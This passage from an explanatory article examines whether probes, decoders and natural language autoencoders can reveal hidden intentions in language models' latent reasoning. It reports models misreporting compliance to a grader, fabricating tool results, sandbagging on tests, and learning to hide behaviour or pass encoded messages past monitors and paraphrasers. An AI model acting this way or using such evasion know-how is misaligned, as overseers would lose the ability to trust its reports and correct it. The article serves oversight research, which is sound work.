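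Detection also depends on how the question is worded. In another test, one copy of Qwen3-4B passed information to a second copy as hidden vectors, and the researchers sometimes substituted vectors containing a different fact. When asked directly whether the message supported the sender's public statement, the second copy did no better than chance. The researchers then asked it 16 narrower factual questions and compared its answers with what the statement implied. This method caught 93.1% of the substitutions, with false alarms on about 5% of genuine messages, but an attacker who deliberately altered the vectors could often avoid detection.

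### Choosing between a probe and text

A probe is the better choice when developers know which behaviour they are looking for, have labelled examples of it, and expect to use the probe on similar cases. It works on models that write no reasoning and can flag the behaviour before the model answers. It also takes very little compute. The small neural-network probe in Wang and colleagues' tests used fewer than a million arithmetic operations per query, compared with 165 billion for the text decoder.

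Labelled examples are often the hardest of these to get. Ferreira and colleagues could label reliance on the hint by removing it and rerunning the question, and Ramjee could label misaligned reasoning because training had introduced it. A developer who worries that a model might decide by itself to skip a safety test has no similarly easy way to produce thousands of examples.

A monitor can detect a behaviour in readable text without any labelled examples. Given only instructions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.88 on written mathematics, close to the fine-tuned monitor's 0.92. An investigator can also find things in the text that nobody was looking for, and can check its claims. A probe might give John's problem a score of 0.9 for reliance on a hint, but the overseer couldn't tell from that number where the calculation went wrong or whether the model had some other reason to change its answer.

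Decoded thoughts haven't yet shown these advantages in a monitoring test. The logit lens came close to written reasoning on GSM8K, but only with a monitor trained on labelled cases. Ferreira and colleagues didn't give decoded text to the prompted model, so it's unknown whether a monitor without that training could use it. For now, developers who don't know in advance what to look for have much better reason to keep the reasoning in writing than to rely on a decoder.

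## Whether a decoder can be trusted when the model has something to hide

A decoder that usually describes ordinary reasoning correctly could still miss a plan to deceive the user. An overseer needs the decoder most when the model has such a plan, because the model's answer and any written reasoning may look harmless.

### Two plans from one request

Suppose two models each receive the request "Please write me secure code". One plans to do the job well, and the other plans to sabotage the code without the user noticing. According to an argument from forum discussions of neuralese, a translator might produce the same text for both:

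1. A translator learns from hidden vectors paired with the correct text, but for most vectors nobody knows the correct text. Anthropic gives this as the reason it can't directly check whether an NLA's explanation is accurate.
2. Developers therefore train the translator on something they do know, such as the request the model was answering.
3. One request can lead to different thoughts, including an honest plan and a plan for sabotage.
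4. The training data gives the request as the correct text for both vectors, so the translator gets its best score by printing "Please write me secure code" each time.

The translator minimises −log p(request | h), where h is the hidden vector. This loss is zero when the request is assigned a probability of 1 for both vectors, so the translator can ignore the difference between them without increasing the loss.

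An early experiment in translating neuralese avoided this problem because its agents had nothing to hide. One agent saw two pictures of birds, one marked with a star, and sent a vector to a second agent, which saw the pictures without the star. A classifier then learned to predict from the vector which picture had the star. Recovering that part of the context was enough to translate the vector, which didn't need to convey anything else. The request for secure code, by contrast, doesn't include what the overseer wants to know.

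Developers could avoid the fourth step by using training examples like LatentQA's, where they know the correct answer. They could instruct a model to sabotage its code in half the examples and train the translator to tell the two halves apart. But a plan that a model formed by itself may not resemble one that came from its instructions.

Another option is to search for a sentence that puts the model in the same internal state as the vector. But one vector may take many tokens to express, so the sentence may produce more internal states than there are vectors to compare them with. Different inputs can also produce the same state, and a sentence optimised to match a state is often gibberish. NLAs reduce the first and last of these problems. Their reconstructor turns text of any length into one vector, and a penalty keeps the text close to ordinary English.

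### What reconstruction can leave out

The reconstruction test is the main reply to the same-request argument. If the honest plan and the sabotage plan produce different vectors, a single explanation can't rebuild both exactly, so the test favours explanations that mention the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might therefore report honestly even when the model would lie if asked.

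One of their examples supports this. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke an instruction during training and added a line to its output saying it had complied. The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the output contained no such reasoning. A translator that only repeated the request would have missed this. But the vector may have held only the broken instruction and the false line, and the verbaliser could have inferred the deception from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can infer things that are not in the vector.

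Reconstruction can also reward a verbaliser for repeating the model's input. Bazzani and Mossing note that copying the context word for word would satisfy the objective, since the context produced the vector. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the context. They can't copy all of it because it is longer than the explanation, although a short request would fit.

A more serious weakness is that an intention may be too small a part of the vector to noticeably affect the score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hidden intention accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's vectors, and an NLA's text explains 75% of the variance without mentioning the intention. Adding a perfect description of it would raise the score only from 0.750 to 0.751. The unexplained 25% is 250 times as large as the intention's share, so an overseer can't tell from the score whether the text includes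 the intention.

Because of the length limit, mentioning the intention can even lower the reward, for example if ten tokens about it replace ten tokens that explained 0.2% of the variance. Rarity weakens the incentive further. If only one vector in a thousand contained such an intention, describing it every time would raise the average score by about 0.000001. Yet the intention could determine what the model does, because later layers may respond strongly to a small part of a vector.

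The real share of variance is unknown and may be much larger than 0.1%. Denamganaï made the closest measurement by changing NLA explanations in several ways and recording how much further the rebuilt vector's direction was from the true one's.

| Change to the explanation | Average extra error, in degrees |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 |
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05 |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 |
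| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86 |

One of the false claims changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of what the user wanted. This added very little error because the rebuilt vector already pointed about 22 degrees away from the true one, and changing the word moved it by only about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. For small angles, the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06.

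A true explanation in different words disturbed the reconstruction far more than a false one in nearly the same words. Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, and a model may represent a plan more or less distinctly than a detail like "trademark". Denamganaï suggests also training NLAs to rank true explanations above closely matched false ones. This would address the weakness directly, but it requires knowing which explanation is true, and nobody knows that for hidden intentions.

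### What an edit can confirm

A causal edit can show that the state behind an explanation affects the model's behaviour. In their experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" and take the effect as evidence that the explanation captured what Claude Opus 4.6 believed about its situation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for a weaker interpretation. The edit adds information to the vector, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

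The same paper presents an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as a better test. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misinterpreted the feature, the model would probably have given a different answer. The features came from a substitute model built to imitate Haiku, so the test still depended partly on that substitute, but the researchers checked the result on Haiku itself.

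A more basic limit is that researchers can edit only what the explanation mentions. If it leaves out a hidden aim, such as the sabotage plan, they have nothing to edit. They could instead replace the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the text. If the model then stopped sabotaging the code but otherwise worked normally, that result could reveal the omission. Current NLAs may be too inaccurate for this test.

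An explanation can also mention deception when the model isn't planning to deceive. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, though it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, confirmed that the model had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool.

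### Models whose secrets researchers know

Researchers can test a decoder on a model in which they have planted a hidden aim, so that they know what the decoder should reveal. In Anthropic's audit of such a model, agents using an NLA found the aim more often than agents without one, but in at most 15% of attempts when they had no access to the training data.

With a success rate that low, failing to find a hidden aim is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit would detect it 15% of the time, with no false alarms. A clean report would lower the chance only to 0.10 × 0.85/(0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90), or about 8.6%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that regulators may treat the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence.

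Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs can reveal lies that nobody planted. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as checking a status, that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where the model made up a result without disclosing it, then looked in the NLA's explanations for signs that the model internally represented the result as false. Some explanations included phrases like "mock license records", but results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare different kinds of NLA with this test.

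Another experiment tested whether NLAs can reveal things a model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own vectors than when it read the essays. An NLA can therefore find information that direct questioning misses. But Qwen3-8B was probably failing to express what it had picked up, which is different from trying to hide it.

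A test on a planted secret may also overstate what a decoder would find in practice. The researchers already know what the decoder should find, and an aim they trained into the model may leave clearer traces than one that develops unnoticed. Julian Schulz writes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that models increasingly recognise tests and may deliberately underperform on them.

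### Thoughts with no short verbal equivalent

Some thoughts may be hard to put into words even if the model isn't hiding anything. A common example is rotating several shapes at once to see whether they fit together. Each shape's position takes three numbers and its orientation takes three angles, so describing three shapes at ten moments would take 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 numbers. Even if the list were complete and accurate, few readers could tell from it whether the shapes fit.

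One reply is that the record could use pictures instead of words. Some models can generate images as well as text, so a decoder could draw the shapes or produce a short video of them turning. This works for shapes because people can understand pictures of them, but it wouldn't help with an abstract idea that people have no word or picture for.

Schulz calls that possibility "alien reasoning". The text might read like an advanced mathematical proof to someone untrained in the field, who knows the words but can't follow how they connect. He expects this only in very capable models, and it could also happen in a written chain of thought.

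An overseer may not need a complete translation. For most purposes, "the model is rotating the parts to see whether they fit" is enough, just as a manager can know what an engineer is working on without following every calculation. Schulz makes a similar argument about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to Schulz, a safety case needs evidence that the model can't reason its way to a catastrophe without the monitor noticing, rather than a perfect account of the model's reasoning. A short summary could provide that evidence unless it omits the dangerous part.

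Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model trained to behave badly when it sees a certain trigger may be unable to describe that trigger, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the same model, so it might be unable to describe the trigger either. The researchers haven't found this to be a barrier in their audits so far, but they might not notice information that an NLA failed to mention.

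### Rewarding harmless-looking text

The problems so far arise even if nobody trains the model to produce reassuring text. A developer might make them worse by using the decoder's output as part of the model's reward, for instance by penalising any thought that decodes to a plan for sabotage. The model could then reduce the penalty by giving up the plan or by representing it in a way the decoder misses.

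Experiments with written reasoning show that the second outcome is a real possibility. Schulz summarises several:

- Baker and colleagues trained models against a monitor that read their chains of thought. This reduced some unwanted behaviour, but models could also learn to stop writing about the behaviour while continuing it.
- Emmons and colleagues found that enough reinforcement learning against a monitor eventually allowed a model to evade it completely.
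- Skaf and colleagues penalised specific strings of text. Models learned to encode the forbidden content and applied the same approach to content that had never been penalised.
- Marks and colleagues penalised only the final output. Mentions of cheating became less common in the chain of thought too, even though the models kept cheating.

None of these experiments used continuous thoughts with a decoder, so extending their results to latent reasoning is an inference. There are reasons to expect at least as much trouble there. A continuous vector has more room than a sentence for content the decoder doesn't print. If the developer trains through the decoder, as SIM-CoT does, the training signal also specifies exactly how to change the vector to get different text. With a written chain of thought, training has to find such changes by trial and error.

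Keeping the decoder's output out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure towards evading it. Schulz points out that developers also select for models that evade a monitor when they use it to choose which models to keep or which training methods to adopt. Suppose ten of 100 candidate models have a hidden aim and the decoder reveals eight of them. If the developer discards those eight, the share of models with a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 2%. But the decoder has already missed the two that remain, so running it again would provide little reassurance.

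### Private codes

A reasoner and a decoder trained together could also learn to use text in ways that depart from its ordinary meaning. For example, they might produce a harmless remark about error handling whenever the code contains a flaw. This can happen only if the reward depends on a component that can learn the new meaning. SIM-CoT leaves less room for this because its decoder has to reproduce a fixed written solution.

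NLAs are free to develop a code in their wording, since the verbaliser and reconstructor train together and neither has to match a fixed text. But the paraphrasing tests by Denamganaï and Anthropic suggest that current NLAs don't depend heavily on such a code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the damage from rewording didn't grow during training.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. In Denamganaï's tests, about 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way towards an unrelated explanation, and a reader couldn't tell which rewrites would do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that much stronger training would probably lead to hidden codes eventually.

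The choice of claims could also carry a code, which would survive paraphrasing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), the study that trained an NLA on deliberately false summaries, compares this possibility to an experiment on subliminal learning. In that experiment, a model picked up another model's preference for certain animals from that model's preferences about numbers.

Paraphrasing can also disrupt a code while a system is running, if the system's later reasoning depends on the text. The note-taker proposal uses paraphrasing this way, but paraphrasing would not affect SIM-CoT's reasoning, which never receives the decoder's text. Even when the text does feed back into the reasoning, models can learn to get a code past the paraphraser. Schulz cites an experiment in which Mathew and colleagues trained two language models to pass hidden messages despite a paraphraser meant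 to stop them, and the models succeeded.

Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, the model probably isn't relying on a code that paraphrasing would destroy. If performance falls, the developer could train with one paraphraser and then use a very different one, hoping that a code suited to the first wouldn't survive the second. The developer could also have a model with fixed weights read the text, because that model can't learn a new code during training.

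### Keeping the decoder out of training

Schulz proposes a more general approach, in which a separate model translates an unreadable chain of thought into a readable one. The reasoner would think in whatever form worked best, including vectors, and would never receive a reward based on the translation. The translator would be trained separately, only to produce text that a monitor can use.

He contrasts this with having the reasoner interpret its own thoughts, as when Hao and colleagues made Coconut continue in words. If the same weights produce both the thoughts and the explanation, training that changes one may also change the other. A separate translator avoids this, and the reasoner could hide something only by misleading the translator or cooperating with it.

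A separate translator also has practical benefits. Developers often want to shorten chains of thought because long ones are expensive, but a translator that runs only in high-risk situations could write at length. Developers could also keep the translation private and show users a cleaned-up account, without having to train the translator to leave out embarrassing or sensitive material.

Keeping the translator from ever influencing the reasoner is the strongest reply to the worry about training pressure, but it doesn't answer the other objections. Such a translator can still learn to repeat the request, and it can omit a small part of the vector or lack words for an unfamiliar idea. Schulz leaves open which architecture and training method to use, and how to distinguish a faithful translation from a merely plausible one.

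The translator also needs updating as the reasoner changes, or it will become out of date, as DLR's fixed decoder might. But to retrain it on the new vectors, developers again need text that correctly describes them, and nobody knows what they mean.
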